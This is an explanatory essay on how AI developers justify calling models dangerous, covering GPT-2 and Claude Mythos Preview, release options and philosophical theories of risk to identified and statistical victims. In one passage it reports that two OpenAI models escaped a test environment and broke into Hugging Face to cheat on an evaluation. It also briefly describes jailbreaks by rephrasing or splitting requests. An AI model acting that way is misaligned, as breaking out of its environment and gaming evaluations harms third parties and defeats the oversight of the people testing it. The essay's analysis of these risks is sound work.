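# Who is harmed by a dangerous AI model, and how developers justify claims of danger

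## What it means to call an AI model dangerous

In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not publish the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because it feared malicious uses. In April 2026, its competitor Anthropic wrote in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview that it would give the new program to only a small number of partners, largely because the program was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

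An AI model is a program whose developer, the organisation that builds it, trains it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training sets the internal numbers, or weights, that determine what the model produces. A developer makes a claim of danger when it states that its model could cause serious harm and gives this as a reason to keep the model back or limit who may use it. Outsiders have reason to check such claims, because they usually cannot examine the model and the developer may gain from the attention. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release builds publicity, though he expected the caution to be warranted in the case of Mythos Preview.

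### The parts of the claim

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. To check a developer's claim that a model is dangerous, one also needs to know who or what causes the harm, how it happens, who is harmed, and how much worse off they are than they would have been without the model.

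An AI model can cause harm through a malicious user, a careless user, or its own actions. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a classification of AI risks, sorts causes by whether a human or an AI system acts, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after the model goes into use. A malicious user might have a model write fraudulent emails. A careless user may cause harm unintentionally. For example, courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs with incorrect citations from ChatGPT, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* A model may also act on its own. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *Unreleased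 Models Are Too Dangerous To Release Safely*. Identity checks on customers would slow down the fraudster but would not prevent the lawyers' mistakes or the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer.

The path is the chain of events between the model and the injury. For Mythos Preview, roughly, the model finds a flaw in widely used software, someone uses the model to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), an attacker reaches a computer whose owner has not yet repaired it, the computer fails, and a hospital postpones an operation. Each step needs its own evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model finds flaws and writes exploits, but whether the operation goes ahead depends on attackers, the people who repair the computers, and the hospital's backups. For GPT-2, the path ran from fluent text to mass posting to readers who believed the posts. OpenAI's published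 samples were evidence of how fluent the text was, and the company cited existing online harassment campaigns as evidence that people would attempt mass posting.

Severity and likelihood are easy to confuse, and a developer can rate them very differently for different harms from the same model. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. Under that heading, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' intentions, and a sharp acceleration of AI research by AI. It expected the risk from newly invented chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if everyone could use the model, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic restricted the model because of the risk of cyberattacks, but someone who heard only that it thought the model too risky for general use could easily have guessed the wrong harm.

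People forged letters and broke into computers long before these models existed, so the danger of a release should be measured by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

### Four kinds of harmed party

When developers call a model dangerous, they are most often vague about who it could harm. Suppose a company trains a single model that answers questions, makes pictures, analyses software and drafts letters by the thousand.

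A man asks an AI model whether he can take two medicines together, gets a confident wrong answer and falls ill. He is a user, meaning a person or organisation that operates the model directly.

Suppose a pupil gives an AI model a photograph of a classmate and gets back a fake nude. The classmate is an identifiable third party because she did not use the model but people can tell who she is. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people have widely used offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to make intimate images of real people without their consent. An organisation can also be an identifiable third party, as Hugging Face was.

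A criminal gang might use an AI model to find a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, and then attack them. When the company decides whether to release the model, it may have good reason to think that some patients will suffer. These members of the public are statistical victims, meaning people who will be harmed if the risk comes about but whom nobody can identify when the decision is made. Investigators may be able to name them after the attack.

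Finally, someone uses the model to write ten thousand fake letters to a town's planning consultation, and the officials stop reading letters. No individual resident can show that she lost anything, then or later. People who move to the town or are born there inherit a consultation that nobody trusts. This harms shared institutions and future people. OpenAI expressed a similar worry in 2019, writing of attacks on the "shared online commons" and predicting that the public would have to become more sceptical of online text.

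Harm to either of the last two groups is diffuse. It spreads over so many people, or over institutions that so many people share, that nobody can identify a victim in advance. The harmed patients can be identified later, but the harmed townspeople may never be, which makes the harm to them harder to prove.

One act can harm several parties. If a fraudster uses the model to impersonate a bank manager, the manager is an identifiable third party, and the customers who might be deceived are, before the fraud, members of the public. In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI listed the uses it feared, which were impersonation, misleading news, faked or abusive posts, and spam. These uses harm different people, and OpenAI gave no separate estimate for any of them.

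The distinction matters because a precaution tends to address only one kind of harm. The imaginary company might train its model to refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist, which would make the man safer but wouldn't protect the classmate. Blocking sexual images of real people would help her but not the hospital patients. Limiting software analysis to vetted security teams would help the patients, but it wouldn't prevent the ten thousand letters, because writing them requires no software analysis.

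Some precautions also help one group but harm another. A company that monitors how people use its model can catch the pupil and the gang, but only by looking at what all its users type. As Bengio and colleagues point out, users who run a model on their own machines keep control of sensitive data. This also means that nobody is watching what they make.

Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview illustrates this separation. The company put its tests on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and political bias in an appendix, and called them less relevant because so few people would use the model. That is reasonable, because few ordinary users could be harmed. But it means that the danger Anthropic claimed was mainly to people other than the model's users, and that restricting access did not settle how the model would treat a person in distress.

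### Safeguards, jailbreaks and system cards

Much of the argument over release is about safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use of an available model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, and check who holds an account. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past such measures, and it need not be technical. According to Bengio and colleagues, users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, although such attacks have become more difficult. Developers respond by layering several safeguards, so that one may work where another fails.

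A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to The Decoder. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, the model's tendency to act against instructions, and its scores on general tests of ability. It also gives Anthropic's account of how it reached its release decision. Because the developer writes the card, readers depend on its choice of what to test and report. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says it took their results into account.

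### What a developer can do with the model, and what it can undo

A developer that believes its model is dangerous can publish it, hide it, or choose something in between. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) studied the systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their releases in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Five options are enough for judging claims of danger.

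| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nobody outside the developer | Yes, by releasing the model later | Google's Imagen, as first announced |
| Restricted access | Chosen organisations or people, under conditions | Yes, by ending their access | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Staged release | More people, or larger versions, step by step | Future stages, yes; past ones only if the developer still hosts the model | GPT-2 |
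| General release with safeguards | Anyone who opens an account | Yes, by correcting or withdrawing the model | Claude Fable 5 |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No | DeepSeek R1 |

Restricted access can be narrow or fairly wide. Anthropic began with roughly 50 partners for Mythos Preview and announced about 150 more in June 2026 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). The company's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work.

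Staged release has had several meanings. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months so that people could study each version before the next appeared. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes two other forms, in which a developer either runs the model on its own computers first and publishes the weights later, or gradually gives more users access.

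Releasing models to the public with safeguards became the industry's usual approach after GPT-2, according to The Decoder. A developer can also combine general release with restricted access. Later in 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, to the paying public, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. By September, Anthropic was reporting that the next versions of both had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. A claim of danger therefore needs to include a date and specify which safeguards the developer has in mind.

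Whether a developer can reverse its decision to release a model depends mostly on where the weights are. If the weights stay on the developer's computers and users reach the model over the internet, the developer can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and cut users off. Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes it briefly. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, alter them and remove the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Microsoft quickly fixed a closed model after people used it to make nude images of Taylor Swift, but that an open model can't be fixed this way because a malicious user can remove the fix. Platforms that host open-weight models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but copies that people have already saved remain.

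The options listed as reversible are less reversible than the table suggests. Closing an account stops further use, but the user keeps any exploit or picture already made with the model. Keeping the weights secret can also fail. Stable Diffusion's developers planned to start with a hosted version, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

Withholding a model keeps outsiders from using it but leaves it running inside the company, so it addresses only part of the problem if the feared harm comes from the model acting on its own. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its own staff widely use an early Mythos Preview, in case the model damaged internal systems. In November, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between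 the power of AI and human control of it widening dangerously fast. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported that some researchers have questioned whether companies should keep training more capable models before safety methods improve.

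### Named losers and unnamed beneficiaries

Withholding a model also puts some people at a disadvantage, and they can often be named. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its partner programme, listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and seven other outside organisations that would use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their systems. A security firm left off the list could quantify its disadvantage against a competitor that was on it. Anthropic acknowledged a related problem when it promised that security professionals could apply for exemption if its planned safeguards hindered their legitimate work. By October 2026 the exemption programme had three tiers of access.

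Withholding a model's weights also harms researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that much AI research requires downloading a model and examining its internals, and that scientists cannot reproduce a result once a company has retired the closed model behind it. Bengio and colleagues include communities in poorer regions among those harmed, since they may depend on open weights to adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Solaiman counts opportunities lost through lack of access as a possible harm in its own right, and warns that closed models concentrate power in the few companies able to build them.

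A few of the people whom the restriction protects may be identifiable, such as a celebrity whose face forgers already often use. Most of those at risk from the harms that OpenAI and Anthropic put first are not. The announcement of Project Glasswing refers to severe consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security", and mentions hospitals and schools as past targets of cyberattacks, but doesn't name any that Mythos Preview would endanger. It could hardly have named them, since nobody knew where an attacker would strike.

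The people harmed by restricting a model overlap with the people the restriction protects, which complicates the comparison. A hospital that cannot get the model might also have been attacked by someone who had it. The harm to the hospital is easier to document than the protection. Its security staff can show when the developer turned them down and which flaws they had hoped to look for. If the restriction prevented an attack, there is no attack to point to, and the patients cannot learn that they were at risk.

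## Whether harm must fall on someone who can be named

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that nobody can name the hospital patients in advance. Some think such people have only a weak claim to protection, because each was very unlikely to be harmed. Others think ten deaths are equally bad whether or not anyone knows beforehand who will die.

An invented example shows how much these positions differ. A company has two finished models, and either would save each of five million users one hour of dull work. Releasing the first model (the gamble) carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, who could be anyone in the world. Releasing the second (the ten-victim release) is certain to kill ten users, and the company has their names. The gamble also kills ten people on average (100,000 ÷ 10,000), but it spreads the risk across the world's 8 billion people,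 so each person's risk of death is about 1.25 in a billion.

A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, finds the two releases equally bad and might approve of both. If each victim would have lived another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, ten deaths take away 3.5 million hours of life, while the release saves five million hours of work. If an hour of life counts the same as an hour of work saved, the utilitarian would conclude that the company should release the model even though it will kill the ten users.

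Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, calls this kind of adding up full aggregation. Francis prefers partial aggregation, on which a large number of serious harms can outweigh a somewhat worse one, but no number of trivial harms can outweigh a death. Partial aggregation rules out the ten-victim release, because an hour of dull work is trivial next to a life. It does not settle whether the gamble is acceptable, because the gamble could count as a trivial harm to each of 8 billion people or as a fatal harm to whoever dies.

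### Mill and Feinberg on harm to the public

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement of the harm principle, which holds that the state or public opinion may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. A government that ordered a company to withhold its model would have to meet this condition, but a company that decides to withhold its own model would not, because it is not forcing anyone to do anything.

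Mill thought that conduct could be subject to law or morality whenever it created a definite risk of damage "either to an individual or to the public", even if nobody could name the victim. His example was a policeman who gets drunk on duty. Nobody can say whom he will fail to protect, but he has a duty to the public and has made himself unable to perform it.

But Mill thought that society should, for the sake of freedom, tolerate what he called "constructive injury". This is the harm a person does to society through conduct that breaks no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to any "assignable individual" except himself. A man who drinks at home, for example, may become a less useful citizen. The company's gamble seems different, because the company can state what would happen and how likely it is. Mill gave no minimum probability, however, so it is debatable whether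 1 in 10,000 is a definite risk. If a company could say only that its model might somehow make society worse, the harm would be closer to constructive injury.

Mill also exempted conduct that affects other people, but only if they are adults of ordinary understanding who agree to it. If the ten users had known the danger and accepted it, Mill would have had little ground for protecting them. The people at risk from the gamble include billions who have never used the model and agreed to nothing, so an unnamed bystander can have a better claim to protection than a named user.

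None of this shows that either release is wrong. Mill wrote that when conduct threatens others, society has "jurisdiction" over it, and people may then debate whether interfering would do more good than harm.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harming a person as invading one of that person's interests. He held that only human beings can do this, whether alone or in organisations. An earthquake causes enormous harm in the everyday sense, but it does not invade anyone's interests in the sense that usually matters to law. If a model broke into a hospital's computers without being instructed to, Feinberg's account would focus on the people who negligently built or released it.

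Feinberg also described accumulative harm, which Kernohan summarises in *Rights against Polluters* as harm that many people's actions cause together although no one action would have been enough. Exhaust from all the cars in a city can make the air unhealthy, for example, even though the exhaust from one car hurts nobody. Kernohan argues that several leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from accumulative harms that are also public, and that regulators should aim to protect people's interests instead. A resident with weak lungs has an interest in clean air even if she cannot point to a driver who violated her rights.

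The fake letters to the planning consultation would be an accumulative harm if many people each sent a few. Small risks accumulate too. If developers made a thousand releases like the gamble, with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5 per cent. Each developer could still truthfully say its own release would almost certainly kill nobody.

### Parfit on tiny effects and future people

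In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case of accumulative harm, in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each wired to a machine. When a torturer presses his button, the current in every machine rises by a thousandth of the full amount, which is too little for any victim to notice. After all the torturers have pressed their buttons, every victim is in agony. Each torturer can claim that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each still acts wrongly, because he knowingly takes part in a set of acts that together cause terrible suffering.

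Some philosophers reply that at least one button press must make a noticeable difference, even if nobody can tell which. Each torturer would then risk doing real harm, and we could condemn his act on its own. On either view, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that its contribution was too small to detect.

Parfit's other argument concerns people who do not yet exist. Suppose the disaster in the gamble comes 150 years from now. A model that millions of people use changes where they work, whom they meet and when they have children. Over several generations, these changes affect who is born. The 100,000 victims might never have existed if the company had withheld the model. In that case, if their lives were worth living until the disaster, the release did not make them worse off.

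Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit thought that the deaths of people who exist only because of the release would be as strong an objection to it as the deaths of people who would have existed anyway. He concluded that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. A developer that instead counts only people whom its decision makes worse off has to count deaths next year in full but deaths in 150 years hardly at all.

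### Identified and statistical lives

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a little girl who needs an operation but hardly react to news that lower hospital funding will cause slightly more deaths across a state. He called the girl an identified life and the future patients statistical lives.

When health officials divide a budget between treatment and prevention, they weigh patients they can identify against people they cannot. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler asked whether anything could justify paying to treat people who already had AIDS if the same money could save more people through prevention. Johann Frick examines their argument in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, a chapter in *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal. He defends a principled reason to give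 some priority to the patients, who are far more likely to die without help than any one person whom prevention would protect.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes the same conflict as one between the plausible principles that we should save the greater number and that we should save those most at risk. A vaccination campaign may save many lives while barely changing any one person's chances. John thinks that looking at each person's chances explains many common judgements about such cases, but that this approach may be impossible to fit to all of them.

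Knowing people's names is easily confused with knowing which of them will die. In Francis's main example, the choice is between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Francis stipulates that everyone involved is known by name, but the New Yorkers are still statistical victims because nobody knows whether any of them will die. Similarly, a list of all 8 billion people on earth would not help the company in the gamble know whom it might kill.

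Someone's death can also be certain even if nobody can name the person. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case from Michael Otsuka in which a government must release a hazard over Florida or California. One man, Bob Johnson, would lose a leg if it were released over Florida, while releasing it over California would kill exactly one of 40 million people, someone with an unusual gene. Nobody knows who carries the gene, but choosing California would kill that person as surely as if the government knew their name.

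This matters for ordinary product safety. A model might give medical advice that harms only users with a rare heart condition. Before release, the company does not know who those users are, but they are already in particular danger.

### Judging each person's chances beforehand

Contractualism, the moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, makes wrongness depend on individual complaints. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann, because no one with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers and contractualists do not add complaints together.

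When nobody knows who will be harmed, contractualists need a way to decide how strong each complaint is. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante answer, which is to judge each person's complaint by their prospects before the act. A complaint against a 1 per cent chance of death is then 1 per cent as strong as one against certain death.

In Frick's main case, as Rüger retells it, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand children will probably die. Frick would choose the riskier vaccine, and argues that what is best for each child taken separately can be justified to all of them. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier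 vaccine gives each child an expected score of 9.99, against 8 for the safer one. A parent who cared only about her own child would therefore choose the riskier one too.

Frick would reject a third vaccine that cured 999,000 children and was certain to fail for a thousand whose names the doctors knew. About as many children would die as with the riskier vaccine, but these thousand would have no chance of surviving.

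One can apply the same method to the two releases by measuring each person's expected loss of life, again assuming that each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years.

| Release | Who is at risk | Each person's chance of death | Expected loss of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 8 billion people | 1 in 800 million | 1.6 seconds |
| Ten-victim release, names known | 10 users | Certain | 40 years |
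| Ten-victim release, names unknown | 5 million users | 1 in 500,000 | 42 minutes |

If the company knows which ten people the release would kill, an ex ante contractualist forbids it, since losing 40 years of life is far worse than missing out on saving an hour. If the company doesn't know who they will be, the gamble looks acceptable, because each person loses less than two seconds of expected life and a user who would have saved an hour has a stronger complaint against withholding the model.

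The problem is that the gamble still looks acceptable when the disaster is much bigger. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of 200 million deaths, the expected loss is about 53 minutes per person, still less than the hour that each user saves, even though the expected number of deaths has risen from ten to 20,000. Francis makes a similar objection. Suppose a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either all 800 or a Californian called Ted. On the ex ante view, we should save Ted, because each New Yorker had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. Francis thinks this cannot be right.

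Frick accepts that large numbers are a problem for contractualism. In his example, a mine can spend money either on rescuing a trapped miner, Jones, or on cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones. With a thousand other miners, it would save 20 on average. Frick concedes that at some number the mine should let Jones die, and he suggests that contractualists then need a separate principle about overall well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc, because anyone could defend a failing theory by switching to another one whenever it gave the wrong answer. Francis adds that if the well-being principle handles these cases correctly, the contractualist one may be unnecessary.

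The last two rows of the table show another difficulty. The same ten users die in both cases. If the company doesn't know who they are, each of the five million users expects to lose 42 minutes of life and save an hour of work. An ex ante contractualist who forbids the release when the company has a list of their names would therefore allow it once the company deleted the list.

Rüger builds his main objection on a case of this kind. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the one in the weakest box or leaves the other 25 with a minor but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest box, so each has a slightly better expected score if the villain kills the person in that box (9.62) than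 if he disfigures the others (9.52). Under Frick's theory, you must then let that person die. Rüger argues that making the boxes opaque cannot change what you should do, and that under the theory 25 small harms in effect outweigh a death.

Frick thinks that people need not always find out who is at risk when doing so would be very expensive. He holds, for example, that doctors may use a vaccine without first running a very expensive test to identify the children it cannot help. That seems reasonable for doctors in an emergency. For a developer, it would mean that not testing a model could weaken its users' complaints, so it matters a great deal how much testing developers can fairly be expected to do.

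Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante approach while avoiding this result. He would give the Californian with the unusual gene a full-strength complaint, because there is already a fact about who that person is. He would therefore send the hazard to Florida, and Bob Johnson would lose his leg. In a variation, a roulette wheel picks the Californian at random after the decision. Steuwer then discounts everyone's complaint, since nobody was yet certain to be harmed when the government acted. His approach would protect users with a rare heart condition even if the company did not know who they were. It would do little for the people in the gamble if chance still determines whether the disaster happens and whom it kills.

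### Judging by what the victims suffer

Ex post contractualists judge an act by what happens to the people it eventually harms. If it is certain that someone will die, they give that person's complaint full weight, even if nobody knows who it will be. They therefore reject the ten-victim release whether or not the company can name the victims. They would also choose the vaccine that paralyses each child's leg over the one expected to kill a thousand.

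The main objection to ex post contractualism is that it can mean refusing something that is in everyone's interest. Francis describes vaccinating 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease, when the vaccine carries a one in a million risk of death for each child. Each child would be better off taking that risk, but some will almost certainly die, so an ex post contractualist seems bound to object. Francis finds this troubling but not decisive. Vaccination turned out to be against the interests of the children who died, and one might reasonably care more about that than about how things looked beforehand.

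Ex post contractualists have more trouble objecting to the gamble, because it will probably kill nobody. Steuwer describes a version of the theory, which he attributes to Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, in which a future victim's complaint counts in advance only if someone is certain to be harmed. This version would permit the gamble, since there is a 99.99 per cent chance that the disaster never happens. Steuwer thinks the line between certain and very likely harm is arbitrary. He imagines a coin flip that will harm one of two people unless the coin lands on its edge, and argues that this tiny chance of harming neither should not change what one may do to them.

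Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount complaints by the chance that anyone will hold them. In the gamble, whoever turns out to be the worst-off victim would have a complaint 1/10,000 as strong as a complaint against certain death. By the table's measure, that equals about 35 hours of lost life, and 100,000 people might end up with such a complaint. Each user would save only one hour, so the company should withhold the model. It should still consider the ten-victim release worse, because each of those ten users has a complaint 10,000 times as strong.

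Frick objects to this kind of reasoning. The worst-off victim might be a nurse in Lagos if the disaster happens one way and a farmer in Peru if it happens another way, and neither of them faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. That figure comes from adding up many different people's chances, which contractualists wanted to avoid. Rüger replies that adding up these risks is less objectionable than adding up headaches. Nobody suffers the combined pain of many people's headaches, but the risks here add up to a real chance that some individual will die.

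Other ex post contractualists don't discount complaints by the probability of harm at all, and Zameska (2025) defines the theory this way in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. The strongest complaint against either release is then a complaint against death. If numbers break ties, as Scanlon allowed, the gamble is worse because it could kill 100,000 people instead of ten. The problem is that probability no longer matters, so a company would have to treat a one in a trillion chance of disaster the same way.

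Zameska's own argument is about people who may not exist. He compares firing a revolver at someone when one of its six chambers is loaded with destroying a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Each option has the same chance of killing one person. Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. People who may never be born are more like the person who may be in the box, so a developer who followed Zameska would give their interests less weight than those of people alive today, who are like the person facing the revolver.

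Zameska acknowledges that his argument still seems to favour destroying the box over firing the revolver at one person, even if the box might contain 100 people. He replies that contractualists have trouble with large numbers anyway, and allows that a reader might take the case as an objection to contractualism as a whole.

Francis rejects both standard approaches and argues that a small risk of death to many people can compete with certain death to a few. In his own example, he would save the New Yorkers because 800 of them would die on average, compared with 100 Texans. By this reasoning, the two releases are roughly tied, since each would kill ten people on average. Of these positions, Francis's seems the most useful to a developer because it lets a company take a disaster seriously even when the risk to each person is tiny, while still accounting for how unlikely the disaster is.

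### Imposing a risk on people who did not agree to it

Everyone imposes some risk on others without asking. A driver might hit any pedestrian on her route, and she cannot get permission from all of them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but says this right can be overridden because ordinary life would otherwise be impossible. He proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

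Driving can meet this condition. The pedestrian may drive on other days, and even if she does not, she eats food that arrives by lorry. Hansson requires that the person at risk also gain from the system, even if its total benefits exceed its total risks.

The gamble appears to fail Hansson's test, because all 8 billion people share the risk but only the 5 million who use the model benefit directly. The company could answer that non-users gain indirectly, perhaps because the model makes medicines cheaper, or that they benefit from a wider practice in which many companies take small risks to develop useful products. It would have to show that these gains reach the people at risk. The ten-victim release fails more plainly, because a system that knowingly kills the ten users cannot be to their advantage.

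Another objection to the ex ante view, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it cannot explain why the victims of a risky but useful practice should receive reasonable compensation. If all that matters is that each person's chances were acceptable beforehand, those who were unlucky seem to have no complaint afterward. But most people would think that a company whose model killed 100,000 people owed their families something, even if the risk had been worth taking.

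### Whether to trust the intuition about known victims

Many people feel that the ten-victim release is much worse than the gamble. If they feel this way only because known victims attract more sympathy, their feeling is a poor guide to what a developer should do.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), Deborah Small and George Loewenstein tested how identifiability affects giving. They gave participants money, took it away from some at random, and let those who had kept theirs share it with someone who had lost theirs. Donors knew the recipient only by a number, which the experimenters drew either before or after the donor decided how much to give. People gave more when the number had already been drawn, although they knew nothing more about the recipient. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked for donations to house a needy family and said that the charity either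 had already chosen the family or would choose it later.

In a better-known experiment from 2007, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more than twice as much after reading about one hungry girl in Mali as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. The experiment changed several things at once, because people who read about the girl were given her name, photograph and story.

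The effect looks much smaller across the research as a whole. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of only .05 between identifiability and helping, so identifiability accounted for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in how much people helped. They found the effect reliable mainly in studies with a single victim, or with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty, a victim who bore little responsibility for the need, or a request for money.

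*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) casts more doubt on the effect. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They also repeated parts of the 2007 experiment, using hypothetical donations instead of real ones, and found no effect.

The effect of identifying victims seems to depend on how many there are. *The "identified victim" effect* reports an experiment that compared a single victim with a group of eight, with or without identifying details such as a picture. The details increased donations considerably for the single victim, but the effect was largely confined to that case. The ten-victim release also involves a group, so these findings give little reason to think that sympathy for identified victims explains the whole intuition against it. The experiments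 also measured donations to people in need, and someone may object to knowingly killing ten customers for quite different reasons.

There is better reason to distrust the feeling that the gamble is not so bad. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, suggests that people help less as the number of victims grows. If people respond so weakly to numbers, a disaster killing 100,000 may not feel ten times as bad as one killing 10,000. A developer should therefore calculate the expected deaths instead of relying on how alarming the disaster sounds.

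### When society itself is the victim

Both releases in the example kill individual people, but some of the harms that developers fear damage institutions that people share. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha divides the harms of AI into individual, collective and societal. If the police arrest a man because a facial recognition system mistook him for someone else, he suffers an individual harm. If the system makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people, they suffer a collective harm as a group. Societal harm affects interests that everyone shares, such as democracy, equality and the rule of law. Smuha argues that adding up individual losses cannot measure it.

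Whether a harm is societal does not depend on whether anyone can name the victims. The 100,000 deaths in the gamble would be individual harms, which investigators could count afterwards. The town whose officials stop reading letters suffers a societal harm, even though everyone knows who lives there.

Smuha thinks the law needs to treat societal harm separately because individuals are badly placed to complain about it. They may not know that an AI system affected them, or they may each have lost too little to take action. Some may even have gained and so have no reason to sue, such as a resident whose planning application was approved because nobody read the objections.

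Anyone can claim to be protecting society from almost anything. Holtug (2002) warns in *The harm principle* that if every negative effect on a person counts as harm, the principle no longer protects liberty. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi call this the scope problem in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*. Claims of harm to society are especially vulnerable to it because a critic cannot check them by asking whether any particular person is worse off.

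In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg discusses an argument of this kind from the British judge Patrick Devlin. Devlin held that a shared morality keeps a society together, so even private immorality can damage society and the law may suppress it. He compared vice to subversion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart agreed that a society probably needs some shared morality, but denied that it needs the exact morality it happens to have. A society whose morals change is not necessarily harmed and may improve.

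OpenAI expected tools like GPT-2 to make people more sceptical of online text, which is not obviously a harm, since readers who check their sources more carefully may be better off. It would be harmful if they also stopped believing accurate warnings about floods or contaminated food. Researchers could look for evidence of that by comparing how many people follow such warnings before and after the tools spread. They would need to show that the warnings had become less effective, but would not need to identify a particular person who had drowned because of GPT-2.

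## How laws and company policies define the harm that counts

Companies and legislatures have had to decide which harms count even though philosophers disagree. Their rules for the most advanced AI models can protect statistical victims because they do not require anyone to know who the victims will be. But most of these rules cover only very large harms, and the American state laws also require the harm to come from a single incident.

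### Company policies

Anthropic gives two definitions of catastrophic risk in a footnote to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its voluntary safety policy deals with the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An existential threat is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. For regulators, Anthropic uses a lower standard of large-scale harm, "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage.

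A cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients would meet regulators' definition, but it would not destabilise any global system. Anthropic was reporting under its own policy when it concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, so readers could not infer that it thought an attack killing 60 people was unlikely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps the broad definition and leaves the numbers in statutes to separate documents. It sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

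- systems that help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- systems that replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones
- systems in sensitive positions that could plausibly carry out sabotage
- systems that greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself

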